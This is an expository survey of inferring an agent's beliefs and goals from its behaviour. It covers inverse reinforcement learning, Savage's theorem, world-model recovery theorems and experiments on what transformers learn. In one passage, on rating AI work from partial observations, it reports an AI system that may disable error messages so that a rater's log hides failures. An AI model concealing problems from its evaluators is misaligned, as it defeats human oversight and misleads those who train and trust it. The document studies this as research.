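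$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)} .$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including what it leads to. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the two doors have values of 4 and 3, the agent takes door B 73% of the time.

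Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. It fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But recommending good routes doesn't require knowing why people choose them. Drivers who avoid a road may dislike it or may wrongly think it is slow, and a program can imitate them well in either case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly point out that inferred preferences must be the true ones if the aim is to understand the agent, but need not be if the aim is to imitate it.

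The $p$ in the equations stands for what the agent believes its actions will do. Economists often assume that these beliefs match the real probabilities, an assumption called *rational expectations*, which lets them measure $p$ from data. But we can't start from that assumption when we want to find out what an agent perceives, because its beliefs may be wrong.

Without that assumption, the behaviour can't determine all the unknowns, because there are far too many. In a world with ten states and three actions, a policy consists of 20 independent probabilities. The unknowns are 30 rewards and 270 independent probabilities that describe where the agent believes each action leads.

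Rawat and Rust give a trivial solution that always fits. Set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

To see why this works, suppose that $V$ is zero everywhere. Then $Q(s,a)$ is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, so $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of the agent's action probabilities. Those probabilities sum to 1, so $V(s)$ is 0, as supposed. The equations then give exactly the policy we started with. Because $V$ is zero, $p$ drops out of the equations, so the trivial reward fits any beliefs we attribute to the agent.

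The trivial reward explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that the agent likes whatever it does. It also predicts badly. If a rat turns left at a junction because there is food on the left, the trivial reward treats turning left as what the rat likes. When someone moves the food to the right and the rat learns this, it will start turning right, but the trivial reward will still predict left.

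It is one of a large family of rewards that fit equally well even when the observer knows the agent's beliefs. Attach any number $h(s)$ to each state, and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s).$$

The agent now receives a bonus when it reaches a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a sequence of steps these amounts cancel, except for the amount at the very start, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy stays the same. But the bonuses depend on $p$, so if the environment changes and the rewards $r_h$ do not, the amounts may stop cancelling and the predictions can differ.

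### Estimating beliefs and goals together

Several groups have tried to estimate both what an agent believes and what it wants. The psychologist Chris Baker and colleagues did this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), using animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. The student can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking place. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and walks back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, even though none appears.

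Baker and colleagues' model reaches the same conclusion. It receives a map and the student's path, and it assumes that he plans sensibly, dislikes unnecessary walking and updates his beliefs when something comes into view. It then estimates how much he wants each kind of food and what he expected to find round the corner. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes this kind of inference as

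$$P(g, b \mid a) \;\propto\; P(g) \sum_{s} P(b_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_0) \prod_{t \ge 1} P(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t-1})\,P(b_t \mid s_t)\,P(a_t \mid g, b_{t-1}),$$

where $g$ is the agent's goal and $b_t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are its belief, the state of the world and its action at step $t$. The same letters without a subscript stand for the whole sequence. The observer starts with a probability for each combination of goal, belief and world state, and after each action multiplies it by how likely that action would be under that combination. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* then simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which leaves only the goal and the state of the world to infer.

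The student's path separates belief from desire only partly. He gave up the Lebanese truck for the Korean one, so he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. He must also have thought that something better might be round the corner. But suppose a reward of 1 would have just outweighed the effort of the detour. He might have given the Mexican truck a 10% chance of being there and preferred it to the Korean truck by 20, or given it a 50% chance and preferred it by 4. In both cases, the average gain from the detour is 2, before subtracting the effort. The path limits the product of the probability and the strength of the preference, but the observer has to use starting probabilities to judge how large each one is.

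The model's estimates agreed closely with people's ratings, more closely for desires than for beliefs. This is good evidence about how people infer one another's beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show that their inferences are correct, because the animated student had no beliefs to check them against.

**Beliefs about how things move.** In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) looked for mistaken beliefs about physics. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers gave a program the players' moves and the position of the landing site, so it did not have to infer the goal. The researchers assumed that players chose nearly the best moves given how they believed the game's physics worked, and that these beliefs did not change as they played. The program then searched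 for game settings, such as engine power and speed, under which the players' moves would make sense.

Knowing one goal would not have been enough to infer a player's beliefs. If the spacecraft always has to reach the same place, any button presses are optimal for a player who believes that every button takes it straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites. In a separate test with simulated users, they compared their method with one that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time. The combined method did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

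The players had usually crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. The program found that their moves fit a slower game better. Reddy and colleagues then had the program replace each move with one that would have roughly the effect the player expected. The players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

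This is weak support for the estimated beliefs, although Reddy and colleagues take it as support. The spacecraft flew 30% slower with the program's help, and a slower spacecraft is easier to land whatever the player believes. The players may also have understood the physics but been too slow to act on it. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

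Neuroscientists have a related method, called *inverse rational control*, for agents whose beliefs change from moment to moment. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the method to foraging, and Zhengwei Wu and colleagues developed it further in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020). Their simulated forager moves between two boxes. Food comes and goes in each box at random, and the forager sees only an unreliable cue to whether a box contains any. Trying a box and walking to the other one both take effort.

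The method takes the forager's observations and actions as input. It assumes that the forager acts in the best way given its beliefs about the task, which may be wrong. It then estimates those beliefs, including how fast the forager thinks food returns, and how undesirable the forager finds each action. With these estimates, it can calculate how likely the forager thought it was, at each moment, that a box contained food.

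A forager that rarely tries a box may believe that food is scarce or may be avoiding the effort. These explanations can predict different changes in behaviour as time passes or the cue changes, which can help the method tell them apart. Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated foragers with mistaken beliefs about the task, and it recovered those beliefs. But these foragers were rational in the way the method assumes. If a real animal returns to an empty box out of habit, the method may wrongly infer that the animal believes food returns quickly.

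### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that an observer who knows enough of an agent's choices can infer both its beliefs and its desires. In his theory an *act* assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking door A, for instance, brings a prize if the door opens and nothing if it doesn't. Savage supposes that an agent can rank all possible acts and that the ranking obeys certain rules. One rule is that when two acts share the same outcome in some states, that outcome doesn't affect which act the agent prefers.

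If the ranking obeys all of Savage's rules, there is a probability $P$ and a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

There is only one such $P$, and $u$ is fixed apart from its zero point and its unit.

A bet can separate the two explanations of the door choice. The observer lets the agent choose between winning a bar of chocolate if door A opens and winning the same chocolate if a spinner lands on a section that covers half the dial. An agent that gives the door a 30% chance of opening will choose the spinner, and one that is sure the door will open will choose the door. As long as the agent likes chocolate, it doesn't matter how much, because the prize is the same in both bets. The observer can measure the agent's belief by changing the size of the section until the agent has no preference between the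 bets.

This relies on the chocolate being worth the same to the agent whether or not the door opens. Suppose the agent has no preference between the two bets when the section covers 30% of the dial. It might give the door a 30% chance of opening, or it might give it a 60% chance and value the chocolate at 0.5 if the door opens and 1.75 if it stays shut. In the second case, the bet on the door is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the bet on the spinner is worth $0.3 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1.75) = 0.3$. Savage's rules exclude this second explanation by requiring that an outcome have the same worth in every state. That requirement is reasonable for chocolate but not for an umbrella, which is worth more when it rains.

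Savage also assumes that the observer knows how the agent ranks the acts. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, don't assume this, because behaviour doesn't reveal an agent's preferences to someone who doesn't know its beliefs. A person can say what she takes a bet to be, but a biologist who offers a tick two options has to guess what the tick takes them to be.

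### Acting as if it believed something

Savage's theorem shows that a probability function and a utility function exist that reproduce the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains either of them. If an agent acts as if it believed that door A rarely opens, saying that it contains this belief is a further claim about what produces its choices, and different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

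McGregor and colleagues show how little the weaker claim can require. They treat any system with inputs and outputs as a candidate agent, and show that some combination of beliefs and a goal always makes its behaviour optimal. If the behaviour involves no randomness, some combination makes it the only optimal behaviour. In that combination, the agent believes that any departure from what it actually does will permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating at 18 degrees can be interpreted as believing that it could never achieve its goal if it did anything else.

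McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions will often be useful, but their result shows that an observer can't establish that a system is an agent just by finding beliefs and goals that fit its behaviour. They also point out that a person who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that it holds a number of biscuits whose square is 49. Their framework does not distinguish between these two beliefs because they are true in exactly the same situations.

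Another of their examples shows how a wrong guess about an agent's goal can lead an observer to infer the wrong belief. An agent wants to succeed at least once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step, in which case it enters room X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. The agent cannot tell which room it is in or whether it has already succeeded. It should choose B, because if it is in room X, it has already achieved its goal. An observer who thinks the agent wants as many successes as possible will conclude that the agent thinks it is probably in room Y, when it may correctly think it is probably in room X.

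### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate what an agent believes from what it wants by choosing the simplest explanation that fits its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases, limitations and false beliefs. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy $\pi$, so further observation can't help. The observer wants to find the true pair $(p, R)$ among all those for which $p(R) = \pi$.

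Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

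Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs adds only a few lines to a description of the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human would be more complex, because it would have to include the size of every bias.

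Simplicity would at best produce a near tie between sensible and absurd accounts of a person's beliefs and goals, even if the shortest program describing her behaviour worked through those beliefs and goals. A sensible account would then be among the simplest, but absurd accounts could contain the same program and add only a few lines to it.

Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both halves of any sensible pair, the agent wants the opposite of what we thought, but it also always plans as if it wanted the opposite of what it wants. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. The reversed pair is hardly more complex than the original, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether a person who eats well and avoids injury likes or hates being healthy.

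Hardly anyone would take the reversed account seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject it because we already assume people are reasonably good at getting what they want, an assumption we didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call such assumptions *normative*. Even a fairly weak one can rule out the reversed account.

Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume an agent is close to optimal apart from random slips, but people make systematic mistakes. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved.

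### What further information can restore

Given some assumption about how well the agent plans, several kinds of information can narrow the answer, and one of them is behaviour in different environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter can change where its actions lead. A few well-chosen environments are then enough to identify the reward, except for its zero point and unit. An agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, so no experiment can prove that it is indifferent. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently and the agent's beliefs about them are known.

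With the two doors, the experimenter could slowly raise the chance that door A opens. If the agent switches to A when the chance passes 40%, the prize behind A is worth 10, since 40% of 10 is 4. But this assumes the agent knows the chance. If it thinks the door opens 80% of the time when the real figure is 40%, the prize is worth only 5.

**Known observations.** Knowing what the agent can see, and what it concludes from that, also helps separate its beliefs from its wants. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case where the agent is a person rating an AI system's work. Developers use such ratings to train language models, but the raters often see only part of what the system did. In one example, the system installs software and the rater sees only a log. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the system had turned off error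 messages.

If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, her ratings show only their average value to her. An average of 5 could mean that both are worth 5, or that one is worth 0 and the other 10. In another example, the logs differ in ways that determine the value of every outcome, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues proved that when the ratings determine the values like this, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

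Lang and colleagues also tried four cases with a simulated rater. The standard method, which assumes that the rater sees everything, led to the wrong behaviour in all four. A method that was given the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. In practice, a developer would first have to find out what each rater believes.

An observer who knows what an agent wants can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. The researchers used where each player aimed serves to estimate how that player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. They also had to assume that these beliefs followed a fairly simple formula.

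It is harder to know what a language model wants, even when an experimenter tells it what to aim for. Qwen, for instance, withheld far more of its answers than Kumaran and colleagues' 60% threshold required. It may have underestimated its own accuracy, or it may have treated a wrong answer as worse than the instruction implied. To test this, an experimenter could offer it a choice between a point if its answer is right and a 60% chance of a point from a spinner, as in the bet on the door. Choosing the spinner would suggest that it underestimates its accuracy, provided that it wants points and has no other reason to avoid being wrong.

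## Recovering a model of the world by questioning an agent

The researchers who studied tennis serves assumed they knew what the players wanted and used that to infer what the players believed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) take this idea further in *General agents contain world models*, proving that if an agent is good enough at multi-step goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves by giving it goals and watching its first move towards each one. This reverses inverse reinforcement learning, because the observer knows the agent's goal and infers the model of its environment.

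### Choosing between two goals

The environment has a finite number of states. An action taken in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. The observer wants to find $P$, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

Imagine a robot at the foot of an icy ramp. Each time it drives at the ramp, it reaches the top with probability $P$. The observer can find $P$ without watching it drive:

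1. She gives the robot a goal that involves 25 attempts at the ramp and that it can meet in two ways. It can flash its light now and then reach the top at most $k$ times, or sound its horn now and then reach the top more than $k$ times.
2. She notes whether it flashes or sounds. That first action commits the robot to one of the two options, so she can ignore everything it does afterwards.
3. She starts with $k = 0$ and raises $k$ until the robot switches from the horn to the light.

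A robot that chooses as well as possible switches when "at most $k$" becomes the likelier option. If $P$ is 0.3, the chances near the switch are as follows:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best choice | Choices open to a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 81% | horn | horn |
| 6 | 34% | 66% | horn | either |
| 7 | 51% | 49% | light | either |
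| 8 | 68% | 32% | light | light |

The best possible robot switches at 7, so the observer estimates $P$ as 7/25, or 0.28.

The last column depends on the *failure rate*, $\delta$. An agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With a $\delta$ of 0.5, the robot may pick the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give estimates from 0.24 to 0.32.

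The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in order. The ramp goal has a depth of 51, because it starts with a signal and each of the 25 attempts adds two sub-goals (driving at the ramp and getting the required result).

### How close the estimate must be

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on all goals of depth up to $n$, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

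$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

When $P$ is 0.5 and the depth is 51, the error is at most 0.10 if $\delta$ is 0 and at most about 0.14 if $\delta$ is 0.5. So an observer can learn a good deal about the environment even from a fairly poor agent. The agent also doesn't need to be competent at every goal, since the proof uses only the goals that the observer sets.

The procedure can take many questions. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs up to 25 questions when the goals involve 25 attempts. The observer can reduce this to about five questions per combination by starting in the middle of the range and halving it each time.

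The procedure can miss rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, the error bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.02, even for an agent that never chooses badly. Such an agent could treat something that happens once in a hundred tries as impossible without giving any wrong answers.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals much less. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at every goal concerning the next state, its behaviour puts no limits on any single transition probability. To choose well, it needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If it drives at the ramp instead of taking the stairs, the ramp must be at least as likely to work, but the chances could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. With several attempts, the agent has to compare the chances of different numbers of successes, and that comparison depends on the size of $P$.

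### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement in that world.

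At every level of training, the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and for agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. Richens and colleagues conclude that a low average failure rate can be enough for the procedure to work.

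The error then stopped falling, and at depth 600 it was still 0.031. For agents trained on only 500 steps, it never got below 0.155. This is probably because each agent planned with a model of the world estimated from its training steps. With 100 pairs of state and action, 10,000 steps give about 100 tries of each pair, and 500 steps give about five. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 will be off by about 0.03 on average after 100 tries, and by about 0.13 after five. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to have been in the agents' own models, and the procedure reproduced it.

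The procedure used only the agents' choices, so this is a fair test of whether it can recover a model from outside. But Richens and colleagues had built a model into each agent, so the experiment doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one. They rely on the theorem for that claim.

### The world's odds and the agent's odds

The theorem can recover the true dynamics of the environment because it assumes that the agent succeeds in that environment. Suppose the ice melts overnight and $P$ rises to 0.9, but the robot hasn't noticed. It will still switch at 7, and the observer will still estimate 0.28. That estimate is now badly wrong about the ramp, although it may describe well what the robot expects.

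To treat the estimate as the agent's belief, the observer needs a different assumption. Richens and colleagues write it by replacing the true probabilities in the definition of the failure rate with those of the agent's own model, $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M}(\text{the agent achieves the goal}) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\, \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M}(\pi \text{ achieves the goal}).$$

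In other words, the agent does nearly as well as possible, judged by its own model. The same questions then recover $\mathcal{M}$, with the same error bound. This assumption is weaker than those of Savage's theorem, because the agent can plan imperfectly and the observer sees only its chosen actions, not a full ranking. But it still requires the agent to have a model and act consistently with it. People studying perception usually want to know about the agent's own model, which the original theorem does not recover.

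The original assumption, that the agent does nearly as well as possible, is also hard to check, because the best possible performance depends on the probabilities the observer is trying to find. A biologist who already knows the odds in a maze can check it. She will learn nothing new about the maze, but she can establish that the rat's policy contains accurate information about it.

"Contains" has a limited meaning here. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. A lookup table like Block's could also satisfy the theorem. The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. A robot that knows the odds on the ramp but is bad at working out which option those odds favour will give misleading answers.

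**The good regulator theorem.** People often cite Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, as proof that successful agents need world models. Richens and colleagues argue that its theorem shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret that policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But the policy could assign the same action to every state, just as a paperweight holds papers in place whichever way the wind blows, and it would be odd to call that a model.

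Richens and colleagues also criticise some of the evidence from inside neural networks. To gather it, researchers find activations that seem to represent the state of the world, change them, and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues say this reasoning risks being circular, because it assumes the agent adapts well to such changes, which comes close to assuming that it has a causal model of the world.

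That charge seems too strong for an experiment that could have failed. If researchers change the activations and the behaviour changes to match, they have observed the agent adapting and did not need to assume it. The charge is fairer when they assume the adaptation to decide what the activations mean.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the full state of its environment. Language models usually meet neither condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that don't meet these conditions.

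For an agent that chooses at random, the observer looks at how often it picks each option and finds where the more frequent choice changes. The failure rate now has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the horn and the light would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. With $m$ attempts, the bound becomes

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{m}L} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta} .$$

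With 25 attempts and a $P$ of 0.5, it is about 0.18 when $\delta$ is 0 and 0.28 when $\delta$ is 0.4. For a deterministic agent, the original theorem gives 0.10 and 0.13.

The theorem extends to agents that observe only part of the state, and even to agents for which every state looks the same. This works because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually find the ramp and drive at it, as often as the goal requires. Only the first decision, between the light and the horn, requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing it.

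Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that the agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities if the goals referred only to what it observes. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. As it stands, the theorem lets the observer recover probabilities for states that the agent's sensor readings could never tell apart. Under Ay and Löhr's definition, those distinctions lie outside the agent's Umwelt, so the recovered probabilities do not describe the world as the agent senses it.

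Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, much simpler goals are enough. Written out as a list of alternatives, the ramp goal covers every possible sequence of 25 successes and failures, more than 33 million in all. Each of his goals offers only two, such as one success or three failures in a row. When $P$ is 0.3, the probability of three failures is 0.34 and that of four is 0.24. An optimal agent would therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. Those two choices place $P$ between 0.276 and 0.318.

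### Agents that are good at only some things

Richens and colleagues point out that, for any failure rate below 1, the recovered model can be made as accurate as we like by using deep enough goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, reply that agents rarely stay competent at such depths. They consider deterministic agents that act only on the current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal unless it is optimal. Small mistakes could add up to this. For example, an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each of 500 sub-goals in a row is less than 1% as good as possible at the whole sequence.

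Observers therefore can't always get a more accurate model by asking deeper questions. This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes a depth and applies to any agent that is competent up to that depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. With 25 attempts, a $P$ of 0.5 and no failures, their bound is about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the original theorem. The original bound is tighter when the failure rate is above about 0.2. Their procedure also takes the true value of $P$ as an input and checks the agent's answers against it, so it can only certify which parts of a known world an agent has right.

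### Routes through an impossible city

The term "world model" is confusing. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use it for learned simulators, video generators and even policies that contain a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of transition probabilities. Other researchers have tested whether networks have learned the rules of simpler worlds, in which each move leads to one definite next state.

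Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions through Manhattan based on records of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. The next turn they rated most likely was legal almost every time. A network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

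Legal moves are weak evidence that a program has a model of the game it is playing. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping a record of the board. They prove that a network has recovered the rules of its world if it is right about every possible move after every possible sequence, but a network that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of those rules.

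They therefore looked at longer continuations, as Moore and Angluin had used longer input sequences to tell states apart. In the *compression* test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, two routes lead to different situations, and the network should allow the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour.

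| Routes used in training | Legal next turn | Compression score | Distinctions found | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The two trained only on efficient routes could not recover after a detour. The third, trained on random walks, handled detours well, even though it treated many pairs of equivalent routes as different.

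Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. When the researchers took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Random mistakes in following a correct map therefore do not fully explain the network's errors.

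The researchers had to assume that one fixed map lay behind all the routes. The absurd streets appeared because no sensible map fitted those routes, so it would be wrong to imagine that the network consults this impossible map. The same network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when detours replaced half its turns.

These results are compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem. In a street network, each turn either leads to a given intersection or doesn't, so $P$ is always 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 on the paired goals would reveal every street correctly. The networks trained on shortest routes are far less competent than that, since a few detours are enough to make them fail.

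The researchers also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was only 21%. When two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 53%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

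### Orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a network that predicts planetary motion has learned the physics behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems.

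They then trained it further, on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn this law, but this network's predictions of the force were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

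The comparison isn't quite fair, because the transformer saw only positions. A light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its orbit contains very little information about $m_2$. Even an expert physicist would struggle to work out the strength of the force from positions alone. This limitation may explain part of the failure, but it doesn't easily explain formulas that leave out distance.

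The result is also narrower than some descriptions suggest. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalised after further training, a method they chose partly because information can be present inside a network without affecting what it does. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply that sets out to explain the failure, describes it as gravitational forces failing to emerge in the network's internal representations, which Vafa and colleagues did not test. They also cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in, so the data can be enough for a network that starts with the right assumptions.

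This test requires the observer to train the system, which not everyone who studies a black box can do. The researchers repeated it many times with small invented datasets. Each time, they gave every state of the world a random label, trained the network on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. If the network treats two histories as the same state, it should give them the same label each time.

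They tried this with networks trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. The moves the networks ranked highest were legal about 90% of the time or more, but their labels were only loosely related to the state of the board. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its board matched those on the real one.

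The networks had learned to predict moves, so it makes sense that they generalise from the differences that affect the next move. They still have to be sensitive to the rest of the board, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones a few turns later. A network that ignored the difference would soon start predicting illegal moves.

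## What a system's own words show about its perception

A language model, unlike a tick, can answer questions about what it perceives. But its answers are still behaviour, and they can have several causes. Asked whether a photograph is blurred, a model may say yes because it is, because people who ask that question usually have a blurred photograph, or because the prompt hinted at it. The models Asadi and colleagues studied described X-rays that nobody had sent. A model's report is evidence of what it perceives only if the model would have said something else if its input or internal state had been different.

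### Describing a sense without having it

A model can learn a lot about colour from text alone, because people write about colour so much. It can learn which colours people treat as alike from enough sentences about sunsets, paint and ripening fruit.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and timbres (timbre is what makes a flute sound unlike a violin). The ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. Such ratings can be turned into a map that puts similar items close together. The map for colours was the colour wheel, where violet sits near red although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The map for pitch was a spiral, in which each note lies close to the notes an octave above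 and below it.

Marjieh and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. That is reasonable, but some of the structure may come from how a stimulus is written. A text model receives a colour as text, for instance as a hex code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Engineers chose those three lights to suit human eyes. Red's hex code is numerically closer to violet's than to green's, so simple arithmetic on the codes already bends the spectrum towards a ring. Similarly, a note's frequency doubles with each octave, and a model can detect that pattern in the numbers.

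In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used words instead, asking four models to rate about 4,442 of them on 18 scales. Seven scales cover general properties such as pleasantness and size. Six measure how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the torso. For each scale, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agree with one another. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

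| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

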